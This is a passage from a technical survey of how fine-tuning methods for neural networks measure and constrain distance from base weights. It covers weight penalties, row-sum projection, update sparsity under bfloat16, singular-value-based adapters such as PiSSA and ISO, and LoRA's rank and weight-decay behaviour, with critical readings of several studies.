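For facts, the output penalty was clearly better than every weight penalty. Making EWC stronger raised the share of old facts kept to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Weight decay worked best at a strength of 50, which is 5,000 times the 0.01 in the example above, and a strength of 100 made training fail. In the translation study, EWC was far ahead on general benchmarks and its translation quality was no worse than standard SFT's, while the KL penalty hardly helped.

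The choice of data probably explains much of this reversal. Kaplan and colleagues computed their KL penalty on factual questions like those in the test. Scholz and colleagues computed theirs only on translation prompts, so it did not limit changes in arithmetic or coding, but their EWC penalty used Fisher values from 10,000 general instruction examples. The studies also differ in their reference points. Kaplan and colleagues computed both the KL penalty and the squared distance relative to snapshots from early in fine-tuning, so neither is strictly a distance from the base model.

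Even the successful EWC run lost most of its ability to follow translation instructions. Computing the Fisher values from examples of those instructions did no better, scoring 34.8. Scholz and colleagues suspect that training on translations keeps pushing the weights behind this ability harder than a fixed penalty can resist, but they did not track individual weights. Selective decay kept considerably more of the ability. It pulls a weight matrix back toward its base values only when the current step appears to lead toward higher loss.

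### Row sums, and limits in place of penalties

A layer's effect on its outputs suggests a different norm. If no entry of the input exceeds 1 in size, no entry of the output can change by more than

‖ΔW‖∞ = maxⱼ Σᵢ |ΔWⱼᵢ|,

the row-sum norm that Gouk and colleagues proposed in place of Euclidean distance.

In the earlier example, the three updates were P = diag(√2, 0), S = diag(0, √2) and Q = diag(1, 1). The row-sum and spectral norms are both √2 for P and S and 1 for Q, whereas the Frobenius norm is √2 for all three. A row-sum limit of 1 therefore allows Q but requires P and S to be scaled down. None of these norms distinguishes P from S, because they depend only on the update and not on the base matrix, which multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 1.

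The row-sum and spectral norms agree here only because the updates are diagonal. An update with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has a row-sum norm of 2, while its transpose, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), has a row-sum norm of 1. Both have a spectral norm of √2. A row-sum limit therefore favors updates that affect many outputs but use few inputs for each.

The theoretical case for row sums rests on a bound on the gap between training error and test error. For m training examples, its main term grows in proportion to

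(1/√m) · (Σⱼ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · Πⱼ 2Bⱼ,

where Dⱼ caps the distance of layer j from its base weights and Bⱼ caps the size of the layer itself. The matching bound for the Frobenius norm contains extra factors that grow with image resolution. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in an image, so the equivalent large matrix contains many copies of each filter weight. The Frobenius norm counts all the copies, but no row contains the same weight twice. In a test on a small digit classifier, the row-sum bound was tighter than the Frobenius and spectral ones by orders of magnitude. It was still too loose to guarantee anything useful, as Gouk and colleagues acknowledge.

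Their reason for projecting concerns how people stop training. A penalty matches a constraint of some radius only if training reaches a point where loss and penalty balance. Developers usually stop when accuracy levels off, and in runs on pet photos the training loss was still falling at that stage, or took much longer to settle. Projection enforces the limit wherever training ends. For the row-sum norm, the method takes each row of the update, written t, and replaces it with

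t / max(1, ‖t‖₁/γ),

where ‖t‖₁ is the sum of the row's absolute entries. With a limit γ of 2, the row (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 0.5). The nearest permitted row in Euclidean distance is actually (2, 0), but the algorithm for finding it runs poorly on graphics processors.

Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet-101 on seven datasets and ranked seven methods by accuracy. These are the five most relevant ones, with accuracy on aircraft photos as an example:

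| Method | Aircraft accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 51.8% | 6.71 |
| Row-sum penalty | 58.5% | 5.57 |
| L2-SP penalty | 60.2% | 4.00 |
| Frobenius projection | 69.6% | 2.57 |
| Row-sum projection | 72.0% | 1.86 |

Switching from penalty to projection made more difference than the choice of norm, and the row-sum norm was better only with projection. This is possibly because the gradient of a row-sum penalty involves only the row with the largest sum, so each step pulls back a single row, while projection adjusts every row that exceeds the limit. The pattern had exceptions, such as on Caltech, where L2-SP beat both projections. Like L2-SP's original tests, these experiments measured accuracy on the new task in image models, so they don't show how the methods affect forgetting in language models.

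### How weight distance relates to changes in the function

An early experiment tested the assumption behind all these methods, that distance in weights stands for change in behavior. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labeled photos, and saved it repeatedly. Between any two saved versions f and g they computed the Euclidean distance of the weights and a distance between functions,

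‖f − g‖ = √E|f(x) − g(x)|²,

where E averages over images x. A few hundred images were enough to estimate it within a few percent.

Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the function much more than it did later, and the ratio between distances in weight space and function space leveled off only when test error did. Both distances grew together when measured from the starting point. Between successive epochs, or passes through the data, they were negatively correlated for most of training, so epochs that moved the weights more tended to change the function less. Networks with different random starting weights moved further apart in weight space while at first following almost the same path in function space.

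These networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts where training has already slowed down, so the ratio may be steadier there. Benjamin and colleagues also tried the function distance as a penalty on a network that learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. With 1,024 stored examples, this penalty preserved the first task better than EWC did, but not better than Synaptic Intelligence, another weighted penalty on the raw weights.

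### Counting the weights that changed

A cruder distance is the number of weights that differ from the base model's. It ignores the size of each change, so moving one weight by 100 counts the same as moving it by 0.001. P and S each change one weight and Q changes two, so Q is the most distant update by count but the closest by row sum.

By this measure, RL appears to stay very close to the base model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned models, most of them public, with the checkpoints they started from. RL with automatically checked answers left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. In one case, SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and RL on the resulting model left 69.5% unchanged.

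Much of this comes from rounding. Developers usually store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Around 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by more than 0.00006 before its stored value changes. In the RL runs they carried out themselves, Zhu and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.000001, which makes a typical step at most about 0.000001. At that rate, the weight needs more than 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. At 0.00005, the learning rate in Kaplan and colleagues' SFT experiments, two steps are enough. Smaller numbers are stored with smaller gaps between them, so smaller weights need fewer steps, and a weight of 0.002 needs only eight of the RL steps.

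When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They also cite the finding by Shenfeld's team that it mostly disappears in float32, a format with much smaller gaps between representable numbers, although the models perform no better on their tasks. So a high count of unchanged weights mainly indicates that the weights moved very little, and it doesn't show whether training affected them at all. The comparison between RL and SFT also doesn't hold the learning rate fixed, because the public models come from many teams.

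The number of weights counted as changed also depends on the tolerance used to compare them. In earlier work, Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Under that rule, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 can store more than a hundred values between the two. Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which for bfloat16 numbers amounts to checking that the stored bits are identical.

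Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies a real pattern in the weight updates. Their training software accumulates gradients in float32, and separate RL runs from one base model changed many of the same weights despite using different data. In one block of the model, two runs both changed 55% to 60% of the weights that at least one of them changed, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They also rotated the value and output matrices of some attention heads without changing the model's function. Overlap with a run on the unrotated model fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers RL updates, and they support this with spectral measurements.

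A simpler reading of the rotation result is that a count of changed weights depends heavily on the basis in which the software happens to store the model. Rotating a matrix changes which entries are large, and so changes each entry's rounding threshold. If an update rotates along with the weights, its Frobenius norm stays the same, but its number of nonzero entries generally doesn't.

### A few weights with outsized effects

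Every unweighted distance treats equal movements of two weights as equally large. Some language models contain individual weights, called super weights, for which this is badly wrong. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six super weights to zero in each of five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two of the 1.28 billion weights raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 13 to 47,951. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a single weight lowered accuracy on that test from 80.3% to 25.6%.

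The largest weights in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83, so zeroing two entries moves the model by at most 1.2 in Euclidean distance. Changing every weight by 0.0001 moves it by about 3.6. A penalty on Euclidean distance would therefore be smaller for a model ruined by zeroing two entries than for one with a tiny change to every weight. A Fisher-weighted penalty should handle this case better, to the extent that the Fisher values of the two entries reflect how much the model depends on them.

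Size alone doesn't identify super weights. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest entries in the relevant layers and saw no effect. They didn't look for entries that produce unusually large activations, which is how earlier researchers had found the critical weights in the first five models. The other five may therefore have super weights elsewhere.

Such weights are also poor choices for training. When the team trained between 100 and 8,192 of them in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy dropped to chance. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised accuracy to 64.2%, though in a single run. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how the team chose the trained positions, one based on the size of the weights and another on large activations, so it is unclear exactly which prominent weights the failure applies to.

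Forgetting can also be concentrated in one part of the model. Han and colleagues froze different groups of weights while training on Korean text. In TinyLlama-1.1B, freezing 48 million weights in the output embeddings, which score each possible next token, reduced forgetting by 37%, compared with 3% for freezing the same number in the body of the network. The frozen output weights were those with the smallest gradients, mostly in rows for tokens that rarely occur in the new text.

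These rows move because of how Adam scales its steps. If a token never appears in the new text, each training step still nudges its row to lower the token's probability slightly, nearly always in a similar direction. Adam divides by the typical gradient size, so a tiny but consistent push produces a full-sized step. Raising the stabilizing constant in that division, for the output layer alone, shrinks these steps. In seven of the eight setups that Han and colleagues tested, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. The correction has to happen during training, because editing the displaced rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

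## Distances measured in the singular value decomposition of the weights

For the base matrix W₀ = diag(10, 1), the update P = diag(√2, 0) strengthens a direction that is already strong, and S = diag(0, √2) strengthens a weak one. As raw weight changes, P and S have the same size in every norm considered so far, but coordinates from the singular value decomposition of the base matrix, W₀ = UΣVᵀ, can distinguish them.

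An n by n matrix has n singular values and two singular frames, each described by n(n − 1)/2 angles. For n = 4,096, that is 4,096 singular values and about 16.8 million angles across both frames. A developer can train the singular values and freeze both frames, or train the frames and freeze the singular values. A developer can also freeze all of W₀ and train a small extra matrix between the frames.

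### Strengths, directions or a small core

If the singular vectors U and V are frozen, the fine-tuned matrix is U(Σ + diag(s))Vᵀ, where s lists the changes in the singular values. The update has Frobenius norm ‖s‖, so the penalty ½‖s‖² equals the penalty on the raw weights for every possible update. P, S and Q = diag(1, 1) each have a penalty of 1. Most other updates are impossible because the singular vectors of this W₀ are the coordinate axes, and changing the singular values therefore cannot produce an off-diagonal entry.

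Freezing the singular values rules out P, S and Q, since each changes at least one. Only rotations and reflections remain. For example, rotating the inputs by 8.07° before W₀ acts on them gives the matrix with rows (9.90, −1.40) and (0.14, 0.99). This update, T, also has Frobenius norm √2, but it leaves the singular values at 10 and 1.

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) trains changes like T. It multiplies W₀ on the input side by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects inputs without stretching them. Li and colleagues prove in their atlas that this preserves the singular values, the length of every row and the angle between every pair of rows, however often the developer merges the rotation into the weights and starts again. The output frame U therefore stays fixed, and only V moves. The proof requires an exactly orthogonal matrix. The default OFT in Hugging Face's PEFT library uses an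 approximation, so repeatedly merging small rotations can only shrink the singular values. Some other versions add trained scales, which change the singular values.

LoRA-XS keeps W₀ frozen and trains an r by r matrix R, which connects the r strongest input directions to the r strongest output directions:

W₀ + UᵣΣᵣRVᵣᵀ.

For r = 8 it trains 64 numbers per matrix, compared with 65,536 for LoRA on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The entry Rᵢⱼ changes how input direction j affects output direction i, and the resulting weight change has size σᵢRᵢⱼ. The penalty ½‖R‖² for a weight change of a given size is therefore 100 times smaller along the strong output direction of W₀ than along the weak one.

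The table compares the penalties. The "frames only" penalty is half the sum of the squared changes in the entries of U and V. A dash marks an update that the method can't produce.

| Update | Raw weights | Singular values only | Frames only | LoRA-XS, rank 2 | LoRA-XS, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| S | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Q | 1 | 1 | – | 0.505 | – |
| T | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |

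At full rank, LoRA-XS can produce any update, but it strongly favors those that affect strong output directions. At rank 1, it can produce only multiples of P. If Σ were next to V instead of U in the formula, the strength of the input direction would determine the penalty, and the penalty for T would rise from 0.02 to 0.99.

### Starting an adapter in strong or weak directions

PiSSA and MiLoRA train ordinary LoRA factors but initialize them from the singular value decomposition of W₀. Both split W₀ into a rank-r product B₀A₀ and a frozen remainder W₀ − B₀A₀, so training still begins exactly at the base model. PiSSA builds the product from the components with the r largest singular values and MiLoRA from those with the r smallest, and both scale each factor by the square roots of those values. For W₀ = diag(10, 1) and r = 1, PiSSA trains diag(10, 0) and freezes diag(0, 1), while MiLoRA trains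 diag(0, 1) and freezes diag(10, 0).

Suppose the penalty is half the squared distance of the factors from their starting values. Of P, Q and S, PiSSA at rank 1 can produce only P, with a penalty of about 0.05, and MiLoRA can produce only S, with a penalty of about 0.31.

LoRA's usual start, with B = 0, prevents the first step from reaching some directions that become available later. PiSSA and MiLoRA avoid this problem because neither factor starts at zero. They can also produce some updates of rank up to 2r, because training can replace B₀A₀ with an unrelated product. But ordinary weight decay becomes risky, because shrinking PiSSA's factors removes the strongest directions of W₀ rather than moving the model back toward the base, as it does with LoRA.

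### Spectra and angles after RL and SFT

How well these constraints suit a training method depends partly on how that method changes the weights when it is free to change all of them. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned matrices in two ways. They measured principal angles, which describe how far the subspace of the k strongest singular vectors has turned. They also measured spectral drift,

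‖σ(W) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖,

where σ(W) is the list of singular values of W. Their models included a Qwen3-8B model that went through SFT and then RL, and a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model after more than 3,000 steps of RL. They also had separate SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with matched performance in mathematics.

RL rotated the strong subspaces only slightly and left the singular values almost identical to those of the base model. SFT changed both considerably more. Models trained with RL to search the web, fix software or plan showed the same small changes as those trained on mathematics, and so did two models trained on human preferences.

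Small updates produce small changes in the singular values and the top-k subspace, whatever the training method. No singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the update. The sine of the angle by which the top-k subspace turns is at most that norm divided by the gap between singular values k and k + 1. For T, the norm is about 1.41 and the gap is 9, which allows a turn of at most 9.0°, close to the actual 8.07°. Neither measurement divides by the size of the update, so the results could mean only that RL moved the weights less.

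Zhu and colleagues also examined which individual weights RL changes. They rebuilt each base matrix using only its strongest singular directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. The weights that RL visibly changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance, and with the smallest weights more. Rounding, which hides small changes to large weights, could produce much of this pattern.

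To test the idea more directly, they ran RL on the 1.5-billion-weight model with some weights frozen. Training only the principal half gave the worst results, and the output distribution moved away from the base model more slowly than in full training. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training in accuracy and KL divergence. This is better evidence that RL makes little use of principal weights, although rounding may also have impaired the runs that trained large weights.

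The rotation experiment is weaker support. RL changed a different set of weights after the team rotated some value and output matrices, but this keeps every singular value the same and rotates the singular vectors. An update that followed the singular vectors would rotate with them, so it could change a different set of weights too. Adam could also cause some of the difference because it scales each entry's step separately.

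PiSSA offered a practical test of the claim that RL avoids the strong directions, because it starts in those directions. The team compared it with LoRA in 200-step RL runs on mathematics, using ranks 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at rank 64. PiSSA showed no clear advantage in either model, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA remained more stable.

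Zhu and colleagues blame the collapses on forced movement along strong directions, but step size could also be the cause. PiSSA's factors start at the square roots of large singular values, so the same Adam step in a factor changes the weights more along stronger directions. A fair test would match how far the weights actually move, and would include MiLoRA to separate the effect of the starting directions from the effect of starting with nonzero factors.

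### How much of RL's update changes the spectrum?

A follow-up study by Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, divides the spectral change by the size of the update. It begins with the fixed-spectrum family of W₀, the set of all matrices that have the same singular values as W₀. The Frobenius distance from a fine-tuned matrix W to the nearest member of this family is exactly

‖σ(W) − σ(W₀)‖.

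The proof is short. All members Z of the family have the same Frobenius norm as W₀, so

‖W − Z‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖W₀‖² − 2⟨W, Z⟩,

where ⟨W, Z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The nearest Z is the one with the largest ⟨W, Z⟩. By an inequality due to von Neumann, this sum is at most Σ σₖ(W)σₖ(W₀), and a matrix with the frames of W and the singular values of W₀ reaches that maximum. Substituting it gives the squared distance as Σ (σₖ(W) − σₖ(W₀))².

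The relative residual is the distance divided by ‖W − W₀‖, which gives the size of the spectral change relative to the whole update. It is 1 for P, S and Q, and 0 for T. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average residual was about 2% for the long RL run and 32% for the SFT run that preceded it. In a separate RL run on Qwen3-4B-Base, checkpoints saved every ten updates, up to update 190, had an average residual of about 1.6%, so the spectrum had not moved away and returned during training.

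A random update would produce about the same percentages as these, so they are not strong evidence that RL protects the spectrum. The space of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has 16.8 million dimensions, and to first order the singular values change along only 4,096 of them. An update in a random direction therefore has, on average, 1/4,096 of its squared length in those dimensions, which corresponds to 1/64, or about 1.6%, of its length.

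*ISO* corrects for this with the measure

κ = (d_out · d_in / q) · ‖diag(U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀)‖² / ‖ΔW‖²,

where d_out and d_in are the matrix's dimensions, q is the smaller of the two, and U₀ and V₀ are the frames of W₀. The diagonal entries in the formula are the first-order changes in the singular values. A random update has an average κ of 1, and an update that actively avoided the spectrum would have a κ far below 1. For the DeepSeek model, averages by type of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 after RL and from 89 to 1,364 after SFT.

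The two training stages started from different weights, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on two public models derived from the same Qwen2.5-14B base. The averages were 1.4 to 3.2 for RL and 117 to 4,810 for SFT. The training data and settings still differed, but the starting point could no longer explain the contrast. The unusual result is how strongly SFT concentrates on spectral change, since RL shows no sign of avoiding it.

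Weight decay might contribute to that concentration. In the DeepSeek model, SFT shrank the singular values substantially, and weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same factor without rotating the singular vectors. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, pure shrinkage has a κ of 4,096, the highest possible value. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, weight decay takes 10,000 steps to shrink the weights by 1%, which is about the size of the spectral change that *ISO* reports for most matrix types in the 14-billion-weight SFT model. This calculation shows only that the effect could be large enough. Comparing SFT runs with and without weight decay would show whether it contributes.

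### Reusing the base spectrum

Even if RL does change the singular values, the model's gains might not depend on those changes. Zhu and colleagues kept the singular vectors of the RL-trained DeepSeek model and gradually replaced its singular values with those from before RL. The model kept most of its gains even when the old values were fully restored. Giving the pre-RL model the singular values from after RL had almost no effect.

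Both results are nearly unavoidable when the residuals are this small. Across all the matrices combined, restoring the old spectrum reverses a change only 3% as large as the full update, and inserting the new spectrum into the old frames moves the model by the same amount. A useful control would remove an equally small random part of the update and check whether performance changes just as little.

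Keeping the singular values fixed throughout training is a harder test, because changes to them can't contribute to learning. The *ISO* optimizer applies AdamW to the entries of U and V. After each step it replaces both with the nearest matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 29.4% with ISO and 28.2% with the best of several ordinary AdamW runs. For Qwen3-4B-Base the scores were 47.0% and 44.8%. The team corrected these figures after finding that its code had applied an unintended learning-rate adjustment to the earlier runs.

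Training the singular values alongside the frames made little difference. The 1.7-billion-weight model scored 29.6%, and its spectrum moved by 0.0065%. Training the singular values alone brought limited improvement, but the comparison is uneven because this leaves each matrix only a few thousand trainable numbers. However, TinyLoRA, a relative of LoRA-XS, can improve mathematical reasoning with even fewer.

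So RL can work well without changing the singular values, but that constraint alone doesn't explain the higher scores. Pion, another optimizer that preserves singular values, updates the matrix through rotations and has its own rules for momentum and step size. It scored below the best ordinary AdamW run on both models, although on the larger model it ran with only a single published learning rate. Two methods with the same constraint on the weights gave different results, as one would expect if coordinates act as a metric during training.

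In the coordinates used in *ISO*, a small change δu in an output direction changes the weights by σ · δu · vᵀ, where v is the paired input direction and σ is their singular value. Adam takes similar-sized steps in all entries of U, so the weights change most in strong directions, where σ is large. RL training evidently did not collapse as a result at the learning rates in these experiments. That makes it less likely that PiSSA collapsed merely because it moved strong directions, and more likely that the size of its steps contributed.

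### Do both frames have to move?

OFT moves only the input frame, and LoRA-XS moves neither frame freely because its updates stay within the subspaces it starts from. Zhu and colleagues tested whether such restrictions could describe what RL does to Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a vision-language model that was trained with RL on spatial reasoning and then on robot control. For each matrix, they kept the strongest 90% of the singular directions, found the best approximation to the final matrix under each restriction, and measured how much of the update the approximation missed.

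| Kept from the starting matrix | Median share of the update missed |
|---|---|
| Input and output subspaces | 87% |
| Output subspace | 45% |
| Input subspace | 42% |
| Singular values | 1.8% |

In the first three cases, everything else about the matrix could change freely, including its singular values, but recombining the old directions still captured little of the update. Keeping the old singular values and changing both sets of singular vectors captured nearly all of it. The pattern was similar when the team measured only the second round of RL, which started from the model that had already learned spatial reasoning.

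*ISO* acknowledges that the restrictions remove very different numbers of dimensions, and this affects the comparison. In a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the strongest 90% of singular directions number 921 and span less than a quarter of the 4,096 input dimensions. The part of a random update that lies outside the two old subspaces would have about 89% of the update's length. A miss of 87% is therefore unremarkable for a matrix of that shape, just as 1.8% is unremarkable for the singular values. The result is still a warning for methods like LoRA-XS, which would have to find a different solution from the one unrestricted RL finds. A comparison of weights can't show whether that solution would perform worse.

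### A study in which SFT also preserved the spectrum

An earlier study seems to contradict the contrast between RL and SFT. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game, first with SFT and then with RL. The model has to combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. In the attention matrices they examined, singular values changed by at most 0.005 in either stage. The angles between old and new singular vectors also followed overlapping curves for SFT and RL, rising from 25–30° for the strongest directions toward 90° for the weakest.

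The angles are hard to interpret. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny update can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle. Adding 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1.001, 1) rotates the singular vectors by about 32°, while neither singular value changes by more than 0.0007. Large matrices have many closely spaced singular values, so large angles between individual vectors may reflect this spacing more than the training. The paper's stated method also compares complete sets of singular vectors. For the shorter side of a matrix, they span the whole space before and after training, so the angles between the sets would all be zero. The paper is a draft with to-do notes, and it is unclear what the plotted curves measure.

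*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller follow-up from the same first author, reports much smaller rotations. It compares subspaces of the strongest input directions. After SFT, the angle was below 1° for up to 384 directions and reached 13.9° at 512. For the RL stage, it ranged from 0.3° to 1.0°. These results leave little evidence that SFT and RL both rotate the weights by large amounts, but the finding that SFT barely changes the singular values still stands.

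Step size probably explains much of the difference from the results of Zhu's team. A short run at a low learning rate changes the spectrum little in absolute terms, whether it uses SFT or RL. Jin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for SFT, the same rate Zhu's team used in its own RL runs. Their largest SFT run used 100,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 1,600 steps, so a typical weight could move by at most about 0.0016. Most of the SFT models in Zhu's comparisons were public ones that other teams had trained on large collections of worked solutions.

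That argument reconciles the absolute changes, but it leaves open whether SFT always changes the spectrum disproportionately for the size of its update. A random update whose entries are typically 0.0016 changes a typical singular value by about 0.0016, and the largest of thousands of such changes would be several times that. A maximum of 0.005 is therefore compatible with a random update. If the weights moved much less than the limit, that maximum could even indicate disproportionate spectral change. Computing κ for these card-game models would answer the question, as would SFT and RL runs from one base model with the same learning rate, weight decay and total movement of the weights.

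### Restoring and protecting singular vectors

Jin and colleagues also used the card-game experiments to test whether the change in behavior depends on the singular values or the singular vectors. Their main measure was accuracy under a changed rule, in which the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. This accuracy peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. Restoring the singular values from the early peak had almost no effect under either rule. Restoring the singular vectors had a much larger effect. In Llama, restoring the vectors for the 768 strongest or the 1,024 weakest directions recovered some accuracy under the changed rule, but the effect was smaller in Qwen.

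As in *ISO*, the comparison is uneven because the frames contain nearly all of a matrix's dimensions. Restoring one part of the frames at a time is more informative because it can show which directions matter. In the draft study, replacing the RL-trained models' frames with those from the end of SFT lowered accuracy under the changed rule from 16.2% to 10.6% for Llama, but only from 19.8% to 19.0% for Qwen, a drop of about two of the 234 test questions.

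The follow-up also turned the idea into a constraint on SFT. At each step, the method removes the part of the gradient G that involves the k strongest input or output directions:

G′ = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) G (I − VₖVₖᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. In the small example with k = 1, this allows S and forbids P, Q and T, while LoRA-XS at rank 1 allows P and forbids the other three. Over the last five of twelve checkpoints, average accuracy under the changed rule was 8.5% with protection and 5.7% without it. Accuracy under the original rule was also slightly higher with protection, at 71% against 69%.

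The benefit is about seven more correct answers out of 234, and the reason is uncertain. Protection kept the 256 strongest input directions from rotating, but ordinary SFT had rotated them by less than 1°. Either very small rotations of strong directions matter, or the constraint helps in another way, perhaps by making each update smaller. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary. A control that removes an equally large but randomly chosen part of each gradient would show whether the benefit depends on protecting the strong directions in particular.

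## LoRA factors as a constraint and as a penalty

Ordinary LoRA adds an update ΔW = s·BA to the base matrix, where s = α/r. The update can use any input and output directions, regardless of the base matrix's singular vectors, but no more than r of each. This limit on rank is a constraint, and developers often add a penalty by applying weight decay to B and A.

### The cone of low-rank updates

If LoRA can produce an update, it can also produce every multiple of it, because scaling B scales the product. The matrices it can reach therefore form a cone with the base model at its tip. Unlike a limit on distance, which allows every sufficiently small update, this cone excludes some updates however small they are. At rank 1, LoRA can produce P = diag(√2, 0) and S = diag(0, √2), but it cannot produce their average, which has rank 2, or even 0.001 times Q = diag(1, 1). Li and colleagues note in their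 survey of LoRA that the factors enforce the rank cap automatically, so a standard optimizer needs no extra step to respect it.

Whether LoRA's rank cap matters depends on the task. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) illustrates this with 2×2 updates whose top-left entry is 1, off-diagonal entries are x and y, and bottom-right entry is z. Such an update has rank 1 exactly when z = xy. If the task requires y = −x and z = −4, two rank-1 updates fit, with x = 2 and x = −2. If it requires y = −x and z = 4, no rank-1 update fits, because xy = −x² is never positive.

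When the model's outputs change linearly with the update, some optimal solution provably has a rank r that satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN, where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of outputs for each. With 100 examples and one output, rank 13 is enough. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 outputs, so for 100 predicted tokens the formula guarantees only a solution of rank 2,529 or less. That bound is too large to show whether a rank of 8 or 16 is enough for a language model.

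At the start of training, the available directions are even more limited. Only changes in B matter at first, and a small change δB changes the weights by s·δB·A₀, where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Every row of the first update is therefore a linear combination of the r rows of A₀. If A₀ = (0.6, 0.8) at rank 1, every row of the first update is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), so the first step can't produce P or S. Training can reach either one later, once A has turned toward (1, 0) or (0, 1).

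Li and colleagues' atlas gives a way to estimate how long this early phase lasts. It uses a known solution for gradient descent with very small steps, which assumes that the rows of A₀ are perpendicular and all have the same squared length c. Nearly all the growth of a singular value of the update comes from B as long as that value is well below

(sc/2) · √(η_B/η_A),

where η_B and η_A are the learning rates of the two factors. Hugging Face's PEFT library starts with c at about 1/3, so for s = 2 and equal learning rates the threshold is 1/3. Even at the threshold, changes in A account for only about 15% of the growth. This fits earlier experiments, cited in the atlas, in which a random A that was never trained did nearly as well as a tuned one.

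QLoRA saves memory by rounding the frozen weights to a coarse format, so both the constraint and the weight decay keep the model near the rounded weights rather than the original base model. The rounding error usually has full rank, so a low-rank update can't fully undo it. LoftQ sets the starting factors to cancel the r largest components of the error. According to the atlas, though, the PEFT library's version doesn't account for the scale s. At s = 2, its correction is twice as large as it should be, which leaves an error with the same Frobenius norm as before.

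ReLoRA repeatedly merges the product of the LoRA factors into the frozen weights and starts again with new rank-r factors, so after k rounds the total update can reach rank kr. In each round, the rank limit applies to the change from the latest merged model, and weight decay pulls toward that model instead of the original one.

### What α and the learning rates change

A small step of gradient descent on the factors changes the weights by

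−s² (η_B · ∇L · AᵀA + η_A · BBᵀ · ∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The first term comes from moving B and the second from moving A. The expression in brackets, with s² in front, is the matrix K from the cost formula applied to the gradient, so the scale and both learning rates are part of the metric. Doubling α makes this step four times as large. Under Adam, which cancels the overall size of each factor's gradient, it makes the step twice as large.

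The equivalence between LoRA+ and a larger α is one case of a more general rule in the atlas. Under Adam, the weights at every step depend on s, η_A, η_B and the initial size of A only through the product s·η_A·η_B and the ratio of A's initial size to η_A. Doubling α and halving B's learning rate therefore has no effect. With gradient descent, a developer would have to divide B's learning rate by four instead. rsLoRA replaces α/r with α/√r, which at rank 16 is the same as multiplying α by 4. The rule holds under the same conditions as the LoRA+ result, though a developer can keep clipping, weight decay and the stabilizing constant by rescaling them for each factor.

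### Weight decay on the factors

Weight decay on the factors corresponds to adding the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss, where the norms are Frobenius norms. Many pairs of factors have the same product M = BA, and the smallest penalty among these pairs is λ times the nuclear norm of M.

To prove this, write M = UΣVᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values. Their sum is the trace, or sum of diagonal entries, of UᵀMV. Then

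‖M‖_* = tr(UᵀB · AV) ≤ ‖UᵀB‖ · ‖AV‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where ‖M‖_* is the nuclear norm. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, so multiplying by them can't increase a norm. The third is a rearrangement of (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² ≥ 0. No pair can therefore have a penalty below the nuclear norm. The pair B = UΣ^(1/2), A = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ reaches it, because the squared norm of each factor is then the sum of the singular values. If M has rank below r, zeros fill the remaining columns of B and rows of A.

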